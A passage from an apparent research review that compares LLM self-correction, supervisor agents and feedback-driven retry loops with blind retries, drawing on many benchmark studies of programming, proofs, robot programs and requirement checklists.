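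Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, disputed Huang's conclusion. They argued that the losses came from randomness in the output and from leading prompts, such as a request to "find problems", which implies that there are some. With neutral wording and temperature zero, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.92% to 76.00% with one style of review and to 76.49% with another, gains of one and seven questions out of 1,221. Liu and colleagues make a good case that wording causes much of the damage, but removing the damage left very little benefit. Randomness is a less convincing explanation, since Huang and colleagues had also run Llama 2 at temperature zero and its GSM8K score fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

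### Reasoning models

The models in these early studies usually settled on an answer after a short explanation. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought and often catch and fix mistakes during the first attempt, doing part of what a critic used to do.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured self-correction by planting errors. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens (word-pieces) of a solution. A second model then altered a detail, such as a decimal point or an operator, and the first model continued from the altered text as if it were its own. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved 96.4% of the problems normally and 89.3% with the planted errors. Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't trained as a reasoning model, also solved 96.4% normally but only 43.1% with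 the errors. Silver and colleagues caution that planted errors may be easier for a model to detect than its own mistakes. This matters for a supervisor because the errors that remain after a long chain of thought are probably ones the model can't easily detect.

If reasoning models already correct themselves, a further review should add less. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, reports that these methods gave DeepSeek-V3 only minimal gains and suggests built-in correction as a possible reason. But it is debatable whether DeepSeek-V3 is a reasoning model. The paper classifies it as one because its training drew on reasoning patterns from the R1 series.

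*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five models that reviewed their own answers at temperature zero. On SAT, a logic puzzle where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. SAT is well suited to review because anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting the values. On another benchmark, the gains were larger for subtasks whose answers AI judges had rated as easier to verify.

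On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, review raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only 1.2 points, from 34.2% to 35.4%. It changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so it fixed about 16% of the wrong answers and made about 27% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy rose only because the model started with nearly twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, review would have lowered the accuracy of a model that started above about 37%.

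Some models revise too readily. In Codenames, a word game in which the player gives a clue that links several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns. Its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89, while the other four models improved.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, a larger study of open-weight models, found losses more often. Models reviewed every answer on three benchmarks, and accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Some reasoning models gained accuracy and others lost it. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong GSM8K answers but made 31 correct ones wrong, a net loss of four out of 1,319. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs corrected 130 and spoiled 44.

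The limit on the length of first attempts complicates these results. Phi-4-reasoning-plus could use only 1,024 tokens for its reasoning, and about half of its first attempts on GSM8K hit that limit. A second pass under such a limit gives the model more room to reason as well as a chance to reconsider. The study's biggest GSM8K gain, Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 17.4% to 43.0%, also started from a low first score. Command R7B, a model of similar size, solved 88% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt in Silver and colleagues' experiment. This gap suggests that the set-up lowered Llama's first score, much as the weak prompt did in Self-Refine. Neither this study nor *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* compares a review with giving the same number of tokens to the first answer or to a fresh one.

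### Supervisors in larger agent systems

In most of the studies so far, feedback comes after an agent has finished its answer. A supervisor can also step in while agents are still working, and may then improve more than accuracy. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds such a supervisor, called SupervisorAgent, to an existing team of agents called Smolagent. Reading every step would be expensive, so a simple filter that uses no language model calls the supervisor when it detects explicit errors, repetitive behaviour such as paging endlessly through a document, or very long tool outputs. The supervisor can let the agent continue, add a hint, replace the output with a shorter or corrected version, or start a separate agent to verify a fact.

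On GAIA, a benchmark of practical research tasks, the team solved 50.91% of the tasks both with and without the supervisor. With it, the team solved two more of the hardest tasks and two fewer of medium difficulty. Average token use fell by 29.68%, from about 528,000 to 371,000 tokens per task, including the supervisor's own use. Token use also fell on all five other benchmarks, but changes in accuracy were mixed. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 36.7% on AIME, a difference of two problems, and fell by 1.3 points on each of two other benchmarks, one for short programs and one for reading comprehension.

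Lin and colleagues also switched off the supervisor's functions one at a time. Without the shortening of long outputs, the saving on GAIA dropped to about 16%, so this function produced nearly half of the full saving. Accuracy fell to 47.9% without error correction and to 48.5% without hints. Both scores are below the 50.9% achieved with no supervisor. Lin and colleagues take the drops as proof that both functions are necessary for success, but correction and hints may mainly repair damage that the supervisor's other interventions cause, such as cutting useful details from a web page. Chance could also explain why these versions scored lower than the system with no supervisor, since the differences amount to four or five tasks.

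*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made a much broader comparison, covering 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. The teams and the single agent had similar computing budgets, which avoids one of the flaws Huang and colleagues identified. In the centralised structure, a coordinator divides up the task, monitors progress over several rounds and combines the results. In the independent structure, several agents work separately and a program joins their outputs. The table shows average success rates.

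| Benchmark | One agent | Independent agents | Central coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

The coordinator beat independent agents on five of the six benchmarks, but it clearly beat a single agent only on financial analysis, where different agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations at the same time. The Minecraft tasks needed a short sequence of moves, each depending on the last, and the coordinator split them into unnecessary subtasks, such as having a separate agent check an inventory that every agent could already see. These results reflect the division of work as much as criticism of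 it, so they are only indirect evidence about retry loops.

The comparison with independent agents also favors the coordinator, because the program that joined the independent outputs did no voting or checking. Even a simple majority vote might have closed some of the gap. The software and command-line figures come from only 20 tasks for each combination of model and structure.

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under central coordination, and credit the coordinator's checks for the difference. These factors are estimates of the extra computation that coordination failures caused. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. In the paper's statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect on success after accounting for the teams' other features.

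The single agent's own success rate was a stronger predictor. When it was above about 45%, adding agents tended to lower performance. This fits the break-even point in the one-round formula, although Kim and colleagues attribute the decline to coordination overhead. The 45% figure is an average over very different tasks and team structures, and the model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in held-out results. It is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether a particular worker needs a supervisor.

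## Experiments that compare feedback with simply trying again

A worker sometimes succeeds on its second attempt whether or not the feedback was any good, so experiments on retry loops need a placebo, as drug trials do. In a placebo-controlled experiment, every arm (each version of the retry) starts from the same failures and gets the same number of new attempts. The arms differ only in what the worker sees before it tries again.

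In these experiments, a test suite, proof checker or simulator marks each attempt. Once an attempt passes, the task counts as solved and the retries stop. No arm retries a right answer, so the arms can differ only in how often they fix wrong ones. The experiments therefore measure what feedback adds when an answer is already known to be wrong. They don't test whether a supervisor could have detected the error.

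### Small models writing short programs

Verma ran four arms on 378 tasks from MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises with extra tests. Three sizes of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder made a first attempt at temperature zero, then up to eight retries at a higher temperature so that each blind retry would be a new attempt rather than a copy. The table shows the share of tasks solved by the end.

| What the worker saw on each retry | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
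|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt only (blind retry) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a failure notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Comparison with the other arms shows that the smallest model's apparent gain of 12.2 points from test output came from extra attempts. Eight more attempts raised its score by 18.3 points, seeing the failed program lowered it by 6.1, and the test output added nothing. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 2.6 points higher with the test output than with the failure notice. That difference is about ten tasks and could be chance, though an experiment of this size can't rule out a modest benefit. At 7 billion parameters, all four arms were effectively tied.

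Blind retries also used the fewest output tokens at every model size. For the smallest model, they used 63,000 over the whole benchmark, compared with 129,000 when the model saw test output and 345,000 when it had to write a diagnosis first.

Verma repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder, another model family, and again found a penalty for showing the failed program, of 13.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters and 4.5 points at 6.7 billion. Across six configurations, the penalty shrank almost linearly as first-attempt accuracy rose (a correlation of 0.96). Part of this decline occurs because better models have fewer failed tasks to retry. Per 100 tasks that needed a retry, the penalty was between 14 and 18 for all four configurations up to 3 billion parameters, even though their first-attempt accuracy ranged from 20% to 60%. It was about 11 for the 6.7-billion model and 6 or 7 for the 7-billion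 model. The penalty therefore does seem to fade in larger models, but the evidence for this comes from only two models.

The content of the feedback did matter in a second experiment, reported in *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026). The experiment used only hard cases, 290 in total, from three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each case paired a model with a task on which none of its eight earlier programs had passed the basic tests. Each arm got four new attempts, and a program had to pass a further set of hidden tests to count as a success.

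| What the worker saw on each retry | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Original prompt only (blind retry) | 26 |
| Original prompt and a failure notice | 23 |
| Failed program and up to six failed tests | 26 |
| Up to six failed tests, without the program | 15 |
| Failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Failed program and a failure notice | 8 |

The placebo was generic advice with the same layout and number of bullet points as the list of failed tests, but nothing about the task. Real test results beat it by 26 to 11, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple tests). But they only brought the worker back to the level of a blind retry. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the placebo did slightly better than real test results, but the two arms differed on too few cases for this to be much evidence either way.

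The second row concerns one of the three possible sources of a gain, knowing that the first answer was wrong. A worker told only that it had failed did no better than one told nothing. That makes sense for programming, where there are countless possible answers and the worker couldn't see which one to avoid.

İşcan's results give only weak evidence that feedback helps most with near misses. In the 109 cases where an earlier program had passed at least a third of the basic tests, the arm given the failed tests and the program beat blind retries by 10 cases. In the 159 cases where no test had passed, it lost by 8. But İşcan found this split after the fact, and in follow-up runs on near misses, the arm given its own program with real feedback only tied with its placebo.

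*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), a sequel, tested lessons distilled from many past errors instead of feedback on one. Small models had four attempts at each of 40 resistant cases. They solved 10 with learned error patterns in the prompt and 12 with a version without the content. Models with a small set of extra weights trained on the error patterns solved 8, the same as the untouched model, and those trained on scrambled pairs of tasks and errors solved 10. Differences of two cases are noise, and these scores used only the basic tests. The experiment found no benefit, but it doesn't show that none exists.

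### Swapping the proof and the error message

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, ran the most finely controlled of these experiments. Their workers were Qwen3.6-27B, a general model with its reasoning mode switched off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialist model. Both wrote proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks whether a proof is correct. For each problem, Li and Li used the same failed proof in every condition and drew four independent new attempts per condition. Each worker worked from its own failed proofs.

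Li and Li also replaced parts of the feedback with unrelated material. In some conditions the worker saw a failed proof of a different theorem, and in others an error message from a different problem, matched for type and length. If an unrelated failed proof does as much harm as a failed proof of the same theorem, the harm comes from clutter in the prompt. If an unrelated error message helps as much as the real one, the message's content isn't what matters.

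| What the worker saw on the retry | Qwen, solved out of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, solved out of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to write a correct, complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| The instruction and a failure notice | 33 | 35 |
| Both, with its own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Both, with its own failed proof and the compiler's error | 40 | 12 |
| Both, with its own failed proof and another problem's error | 27 | 12 |
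| Both, with another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |
| Both, with the compiler's error but no proof | 41 | 30 |
| Both, with another problem's error but no proof | 47 | 32 |

Qwen and DeepSeek-Prover both did far worse after seeing their own failed proof, but not after seeing someone else's. The difference was 14.4 percentage points for Qwen (95% interval 7.8 to 21.6) and 13.9 for DeepSeek-Prover (8.0 to 20.4).

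For Qwen, adding the compiler's error raised the number of proofs from 18 to 40, recovering most of what was lost by showing the failed proof. The right error beat the wrong one by 7.8 points (1.8 to 13.8), so the worker was using its content. A study without the plain retry in the first row would have reported that feedback more than doubled the number of proofs, when it had only reversed most of that loss. When the failed proof was not shown, a correct error message was no better than an irrelevant one.

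Most of Qwen's recovery came from correcting one kind of mistake. Fifty of its failed proofs used the syntax of Lean 3, an obsolete version that the checker rejects. On those problems, the error message raised the number solved from 8 to 25. On the other 117, the gain was 4.3 percentage points, with an interval from −0.9 to 9.4. Showing Qwen a Lean 3 proof led it to write another one, and the error message made this less likely.

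DeepSeek-Prover did not benefit from its error messages. Li and Li suggest this is because the messages often flagged names that were valid in the 2024 version of Lean's mathematical library but have since changed, and the model may not have learned the new names.

Small changes in the prompt's wording had effects as large as some of these. Qwen solved 33 problems with both the instruction and the failure notice, 45 with only the instruction, and 46 with only the notice. Without the instruction, adding the error message led to 5 more solved problems instead of 22. Showing the failed proof still lowered results on both models after these changes, which makes this the firmest finding. The size of the benefit from feedback depends much more on the prompt.

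Li and Li also ran the loop for up to 64 attempts, keeping the failed proofs and their errors in the prompt and dropping the oldest when it got too long. They ran it ten times on each of 11 problems per model. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of these runs, against an estimated 62.8% for plain retries. That 18.3-point advantage for plain retries has an interval of −5.3 to 41.8, so they may not really be better here. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5%, against 75.3% for plain retries, and that 50.7-point gap is far too large to attribute to chance (interval 34.5 to 66.4).

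Comparing equal numbers of attempts also favors feedback, because each feedback prompt includes a long history, around 9,100 tokens for Qwen compared with 115 for a plain retry. When each method could use 200,000 tokens in total, feedback scored 25.9 points lower than plain retries for Qwen and 73.5 points lower for DeepSeek-Prover. The Qwen interval (2.4 to 50.4) barely excludes zero, and a stricter test gave p = 0.066. The count most favorable to feedback includes only the tokens the model writes. By that count, the two methods were level for Qwen at 20,000 tokens, but feedback was still 28.2 points behind for DeepSeek-Prover at 5,000.

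### Robot programs: good advice that didn't need a failure

Feedback clearly beat retrying without feedback in one of these experiments. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model wrote short programs that make a simulated robot arm lift or stack cubes. Aphale and Singh collected 252 failed programs and allowed up to five retries for each, resetting the scene every time. In the feedback condition, a simple program sorted each failure into one of 14 types and looked up a prewritten instruction, such as a rule to lift the object after grasping it. The model saw this instruction but not its failed program.

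When Aphale and Singh gave the worker an instruction matched to its type of failure, it recovered 85.3% of the failures, against 68.3% for blind retries, a gain of 17.1 points (9.9 to 24.2). It recovered 86.1% with an instruction for a *different* type of failure on the same task, and the same share with one fixed instruction per task, whatever had gone wrong. The instructions helped, but they detected no added benefit from matching them to the failure.

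Advice that doesn't depend on the failure can go in the worker's first prompt. On 700 new scenes, putting the fixed guidance there raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%. After six attempts, the worker had solved 92.4% of the scenes with this prompt, compared with 89.6% with feedback matched to each failure and 73.1% with blind retries. The first prompt also had different general instructions, so the guidance may not account for all of the improvement. Leaving such guidance out of the first prompt is the same flaw that Huang and colleagues found in one of the Self-Refine tasks, where the critique contained requirements missing from the original prompt.

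The content still mattered. In an earlier version of the experiment, generic filler of the same length did nearly 30 points worse than a blind retry. Bad advice also did harm. On a task where the robot had to pick up a nut by its rim, the stored instruction was to grasp objects at the centre, and recovery was 82.5%, compared with 97.5% for blind retries.

One arm did show the worker its failed program, along with the same stored advice, and asked for an edit, but it recovered only 21.4%. Both the prompt's contents and the instruction changed, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the old program. Still, it is strikingly low for what many people would consider the obvious way to build a retry loop.

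### Is anchoring the cause?

The usual explanation for this harm is anchoring. Verma found that 33% to 68% of retries were near-identical to the previous failed program when the worker could see that program, compared with 2% to 14% when it couldn't. Li and Li found that Qwen copied the failed proof exactly in 16.6% of attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%, when the proof was in view. Both rates were under 2% when a proof of another theorem was shown instead.

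A rival explanation is that any extra text distracts the worker. Verma tested this by adding two solved programs for other tasks to the prompt, which changed accuracy by 3.5 points at most. But because those programs were successful, they might have helped a little, offsetting a small distraction. Li and Li's swap is a better test because it replaces one failed proof with another, and it also suggests that distraction is not the explanation.

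Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, separated the effect of the failed attempt from that of the message about it. The workers were six very small models (up to 1.7 billion parameters) that call software tools or repair programs. Gumaan measured how likely each model was to write the same failed action again under three conditions: before any attempt, after the action with a neutral reply, and after the action with its error message. The total change then splits into two parts:

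$$\log\frac{P(\text{repeat}\mid\text{action, error})}{P(\text{repeat}\mid\text{no record})}=\log\frac{P(\text{repeat}\mid\text{action, neutral reply})}{P(\text{repeat}\mid\text{no record})}+\log\frac{P(\text{repeat}\mid\text{action, error})}{P(\text{repeat}\mid\text{action, neutral reply})}$$

The first part is the effect of having the action's text in the prompt, and the second is the effect of learning that the action failed. The first accounted for 83% of the total effect. The second was small, though ideally it would be large and negative. It slightly raised the chance of repetition for tool calls and slightly lowered it for program repair. With a choice of four actions, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the model had seen it fail.

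So anchoring is real, at least in small models. It is harder to establish whether anchoring causes the lost accuracy, and Li and Li don't claim that it does. A rough calculation with their numbers shows why. An exact copy of a failed proof also fails. If 60.8% of DeepSeek-Prover's attempts are copies, spread evenly across problems, and the rest are as good as fresh attempts, it should solve at least 39% of the 35 problems it solved without seeing the proof, or about 14. It did solve 14, so copying alone could just about account for the whole loss. For Qwen, the same calculation predicts at least 27 problems, but it solved only 18.

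Exact copying therefore probably explains only part of Qwen's loss, unless Qwen happened to copy on the problems it could otherwise have solved. The rest may come from looser imitation, such as writing a new proof in the same obsolete syntax. Anchoring that includes both kinds of imitation fits the data well, but Li and Li didn't block the copying directly to check whether accuracy recovered.

*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) adds little evidence that a failed attempt left in the prompt makes later attempts worse. The paper models this effect as a drop in the worker's success rate after its first failure. The model fits one company's published scores on professional software tasks, 76.1% after one attempt and 81.2% after three, with almost no error. But a close fit was guaranteed, because the model has a free parameter for the lower success rate and only one number left to explain. The tasks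 left after a first failure are also harder, which would lower the success rate even if the failed attempt had no effect. Two other systems in the paper started afresh on each attempt and fell even further short of the rate predicted for independent attempts.

### Larger models and separate supervisors

None of the placebo experiments used a leading model. The closest evidence comes from *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini 2.5 and several open reasoning models. It compared independent attempts with chains of attempts, in which the model sees its earlier answers. Independent attempts did better on competition mathematics and programming. The gap remained even when a perfect selector picked the best attempt from each method, which makes the comparison similar to a placebo experiment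 with an outside check.

With up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% to 63% of the programming tasks, about the same as with none, so prompt length wasn't the problem here either. With its own earlier answers in the prompt, it produced less reasoning and its answers were more alike, so anchoring isn't confined to tiny models. In one chain, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts, although it received the failed test each time.

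Better feedback closed the gap for some models. When Gu and colleagues gave the model errors from the hidden tests as well as the public ones, the chains matched independent attempts for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter one. Real users would not have the errors from the hidden tests.

The most encouraging evidence for a separate supervisor comes from an older paper, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023). It compared repair with independent attempts, allowing both the same number of programs. When GPT-4 criticised its own code, starting from many different programs worked better than repeatedly repairing a few. Ten first attempts with one repair each did 1.05 times as well as independent attempts, while two first attempts with ten repairs each did 0.97 times as well.

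In the next experiment, a stronger model wrote the feedback. GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as its critic beat both its own self-repair and its own independent attempts at every budget, and so did the weaker Code Llama with either model as its critic. This setup is close to the supervised loop this report covers, and the results show that a critic can help in ways that more attempts by the same worker don't. The comparison leaves out having the stronger model write the program itself. Also, the budget in the main results counted only programs, so GPT-4's explanations didn't use any of it.

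Human feedback helped even more. Sixteen programmers explained the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, and GPT-4's repairs then passed 52.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% when it used its own explanations. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were plainly wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. A critic that is wrong 40% of the time will often mislead the worker. Current models may well explain faults better than GPT-4 did in 2023.

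The 2026 placebo experiments provide little evidence about such a critic. Their feedback came from test results, compiler messages or a lookup table, and when a model wrote a diagnosis, it was the worker diagnosing its own attempt. A supervisor with knowledge of its own could do more, for example by supplying the current name when the Lean compiler rejects an outdated one. Li and Li also cite a proof-writing agent, built on leading models with a library search, that did better by refining its proofs than by making repeated single attempts. They consider this consistent with their own results because that agent manages its history instead of rereading raw failures.

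### What to show the worker on a retry

If the failed attempt is what hurts, the simplest remedy is to give the model only the diagnosis, which does seem to remove most of the harm. In Li and Li's experiment, Qwen solved 41 problems with the compiler's error alone and 18 with the failed proof alone. Over 64 attempts, Qwen did about as well with a history of errors without proofs as with plain retries (0.8 points better, with an interval from −13.2 to +16.4).

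İşcan's workers solved 15 cases when they saw the failed tests without the program, and 26 when they saw neither. A list of failed tests may be hard to use without the code that failed them. The robot experiment is the exception. Its advice told the worker what to do and made sense without the failed program. Feedback for a worker with no memory of its mistake probably needs to do the same.

Gumaan tested a similar remedy for tool-calling agents. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the extra tendency to repeat it. Telling the agent not to repeat the call didn't help, perhaps because the instruction has to quote it. Deleting the failure made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the agents ran without randomness, so the same prompt produced the same call. Task success didn't change, which is another reason not to treat repetition and failure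 as the same thing.

Who writes the description also matters. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents that had failed a visual puzzle about unscrewing bolts wrote a summary of what had happened and what to try after a restart. In all 24 summaries, the agents blamed execution or observation, such as a rejected move or a missing screenshot. In 15 of them, they said to continue with the plan that had just failed, and they never proposed a different one.

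## Experiments that vary what the feedback says

A supervisor that rejects an answer has to decide how much to tell the worker. In the museum problem from the first section, it could say only that 4 is wrong, or it could point to the faulty step, explain the mistake, or supply the correction. On open-ended tasks, it might name a requirement that the answer missed. Several studies let the worker retry in every condition and vary this message. More informative messages usually lead to more right answers, but some include facts that a supervisor could know only from an answer key or the grading criteria.

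### Failure notices

Failure notices did little for the small models in the placebo experiments, but Yen and colleagues found that such notices can help a stronger worker a great deal. Four models had up to five attempts at each of 85 programming tasks. Each task involved writing one function and then a harder one that builds on it. On each retry, the worker either started afresh, saw its earlier programs with a failure notice, or saw them with one or two failed tests. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

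| Worker and benchmark | Independent attempts | Failure notices | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, MBPP Pro | 63.7% | 80.7% | 98.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6, HumanEval Pro | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MBPP Pro | 52.6% | 62.2% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HumanEval Pro | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, MBPP Pro | 59.3% | 58.5% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, HumanEval Pro | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
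| Qwen3 Coder Flash, MBPP Pro | 45.2% | 48.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash, HumanEval Pro | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

Sonnet 4.6 gained 17 points on one benchmark and 26 on the other from failure notices alone. Gemini 3 Flash gained 8 to 10, and the other two models gained 3 at most. Yen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet can work out why its program failed. Independent attempts may also repeat the same misreading of a task, while a worker that sees its rejected program can try a different reading. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the notice from the effect of seeing the old programs. Still, the combination helped Sonnet, whereas the smaller models tested by Verma and by Li and Li did worse when they could see their failed attempts.

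How much a failure notice helps also depends on the task. On a set of domain-reasoning tasks, where the worker has to apply long and specialised instructions, failure notices beat independent attempts by only 1 point on average across six models. A program that fails its tests usually contains a bug that a good programmer can look for, but a bare rejection gives the author of a report little idea which of 18 grading criteria it failed.

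### Locations and explanations

A more specific message tells the worker where the fault is. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of such messages. It used 2,186 reasoning traces from PaLM 2, an older Google model, on five simple tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. Human annotators or a program marked the first mistake in each trace. The best model tested, GPT-4, found the right location only 53% of the time. When the researchers supplied the true location and had a model go back and correct the trace, accuracy rose on all five tasks, with little harm to answers that had been right. Tyen and colleagues concluded that models struggle to correct their reasoning mainly because they can't find the mistakes.

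However, the marks showed where the mistake was and, because they came from an outside check, which traces contained a mistake. A real supervisor can get either wrong.

In the Reasoning Jury experiment, partly described in the first section, Wang and colleagues tested feedback that gave the locations of suspected errors, using a panel of models as a fallible supervisor. The worker, Nemotron, retried each of the 877 AIME solutions (out of 1,920) that the panel had flagged, under two conditions. In both, it saw the problem, its old trace with numbered steps, and the numbers of the suspect steps, with an instruction to solve the problem again from scratch. In one condition, it also saw the panel's explanation of each fault and a severity rating of minor, major or fatal.

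| Feedback | Fix rate | Regression rate | Accuracy on all 1,920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step locations only | 146 of 372 (39.2%) | 27 of 505 (5.3%) | 86.2% |
| Locations, explanations and severity | 181 of 372 (48.7%) | 18 of 505 (3.6%) | 88.5% |

The one-round formula shows where the difference arises. Accuracy at the first attempt was 80.0%. The panel flagged 372 of the 384 wrong answers, so s is 0.969, and 505 of the 1,536 right ones, so f is 0.329. With explanations, the result is

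$$0.800+(0.200)(0.969)(0.487)-(0.800)(0.329)(0.036)=0.885.$$

When feedback included locations, explanations and ratings, fixes added 9.4 points and regressions subtracted 0.9. With locations alone, fixes added 7.6 points and regressions subtracted 1.4, for a total of 86.2%. Explanations and ratings thus added 2.3 points, 1.8 from extra fixes and 0.5 from fewer regressions. Regressions may have fallen because a worker can check a mistaken explanation and dismiss it, but has nothing to check when given only a step number.

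The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Nemotron got 78 of the retried answers right only when given explanations and 34 only when given locations. Because the 64 solutions to each problem tend to be similar, Wang and colleagues also compared the conditions problem by problem. Explanations beat locations by 4.1 points on average (95% interval 2.3 to 6.1). They did better on 15 of the 29 problems with flagged solutions, worse on one and equally well on 13.

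Some of the advantage came from helping the worker reach an answer within its length limit, which is useful but different from correcting its reasoning. The study counted retries without a readable answer as wrong, and there were 49 of these with locations only and 27 with explanations. Among retries that gave a readable answer, the accuracy gap shrinks from 5.0 to 3.2 points.

The locations were also vaguer than Tyen's. The panel flagged about ten steps in an average suspect trace, and its standard instructions were to include steps that merely built on an earlier error. A worker can't tell from a list of ten steps where the first mistake occurred. Giving only the location of that mistake might have worked better.

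The experiment used one worker, one benchmark and one retry per condition. It combined explanations with severity ratings, so it can't separate their effects. Panel members also had instructions to include the correct value or reasoning, and some of their explanations contained the correction.

Because there was no blind-retry condition, we also don't know how much the locations contributed. Wang and colleagues could have estimated this without new runs, because Nemotron had already attempted every problem 64 times under the same settings. The share of right answers among a problem's other 63 solutions estimates how often a blind retry would succeed. Blind retries could have fixed between almost none and about 80% of the wrong answers, depending on how those answers were spread across problems.

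Severity ratings can also help select which solutions to retry. Retrying only those with a fault rated fatal would take 338 retries instead of 877 and would still reach 85.3%, achieving 62% of the full gain.

### Requirements that the answer missed

Many tasks have a list of requirements instead of a single right answer. Yen and colleagues gave five models 30 domain-reasoning tasks each and counted the requirements that the first attempt failed. Their repair rate is the share of those requirements that the best later attempt met. It counts individual requirements, so it isn't comparable with the fix rate for whole answers.

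| What the worker saw | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| The original task only | 36.5% |
| Earlier answers and failure notices | 34.4% |
| Critiques from a model without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| Critiques from a model with the grading criteria | 73.8% |

A critic without the grading criteria did no better than independent attempts, which is discouraging for any supervisor whose only advantage is a careful reading of the worker's answer. With the criteria, the critic doubled the repair rate. Opus 4.7 did not meet every requirement on any of the 30 tasks at its first attempt, but it did so on half of them within five attempts. Independent attempts took no model above about 14%.

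For two of the models, the critic with the criteria also used a different style, giving direct instructions while the critic without them asked probing questions. The other three models received questions in both conditions, and their repair rates still rose by 28 to 42 points when the critic had the criteria. Access to the criteria therefore seems to explain most of the difference.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of telling a model the requirements from the effect of telling it which ones its answer failed. The benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. An answer succeeds only if the grader, GPT-4.1, judges that it meets every item. The table shows success rates for the first and fifth answers under three kinds of feedback.

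| Worker | First answer | No feedback | Whole checklist | Failed items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |

Giving models the whole checklist without marking the failed items produced about 70% of the benefit of targeted feedback for Gemini and 67% for Llama. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that models can revise their work but can't tell what needs fixing. The models may also not have known what the grader wanted. The checklist doesn't depend on the attempt, so it could have gone into the first prompt, like the fixed guidance in Aphale and Singh's robot experiment, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

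The other 19 to 22 points are better evidence for targeting, because they come from knowing which items had failed. In another condition, where Lee and colleagues gave feedback on only half of the checklist items, workers generally fixed those items and struggled with the rest. So a supervisor that finds only half of the faults can't rely on the worker to find the others.

Naming a missed requirement can help even when it was in the original instructions. On AdvancedIF, a benchmark of instruction-following tasks, Yen and colleagues gave workers the grader's verdict on each requirement. In one task, the instructions were to advise on side jobs and decline any other topic. The worker answered an off-topic question, and the feedback pointed this out. Seven models succeeded on 50% to 83% of 30 tasks within five independent attempts, and on 93% to 100% with these verdicts. The same model wrote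 the verdicts and decided whether the workers had succeeded, so some of the gain may reflect workers adapting to that grader's reading of the instructions.

### Useful targeting and answer leakage

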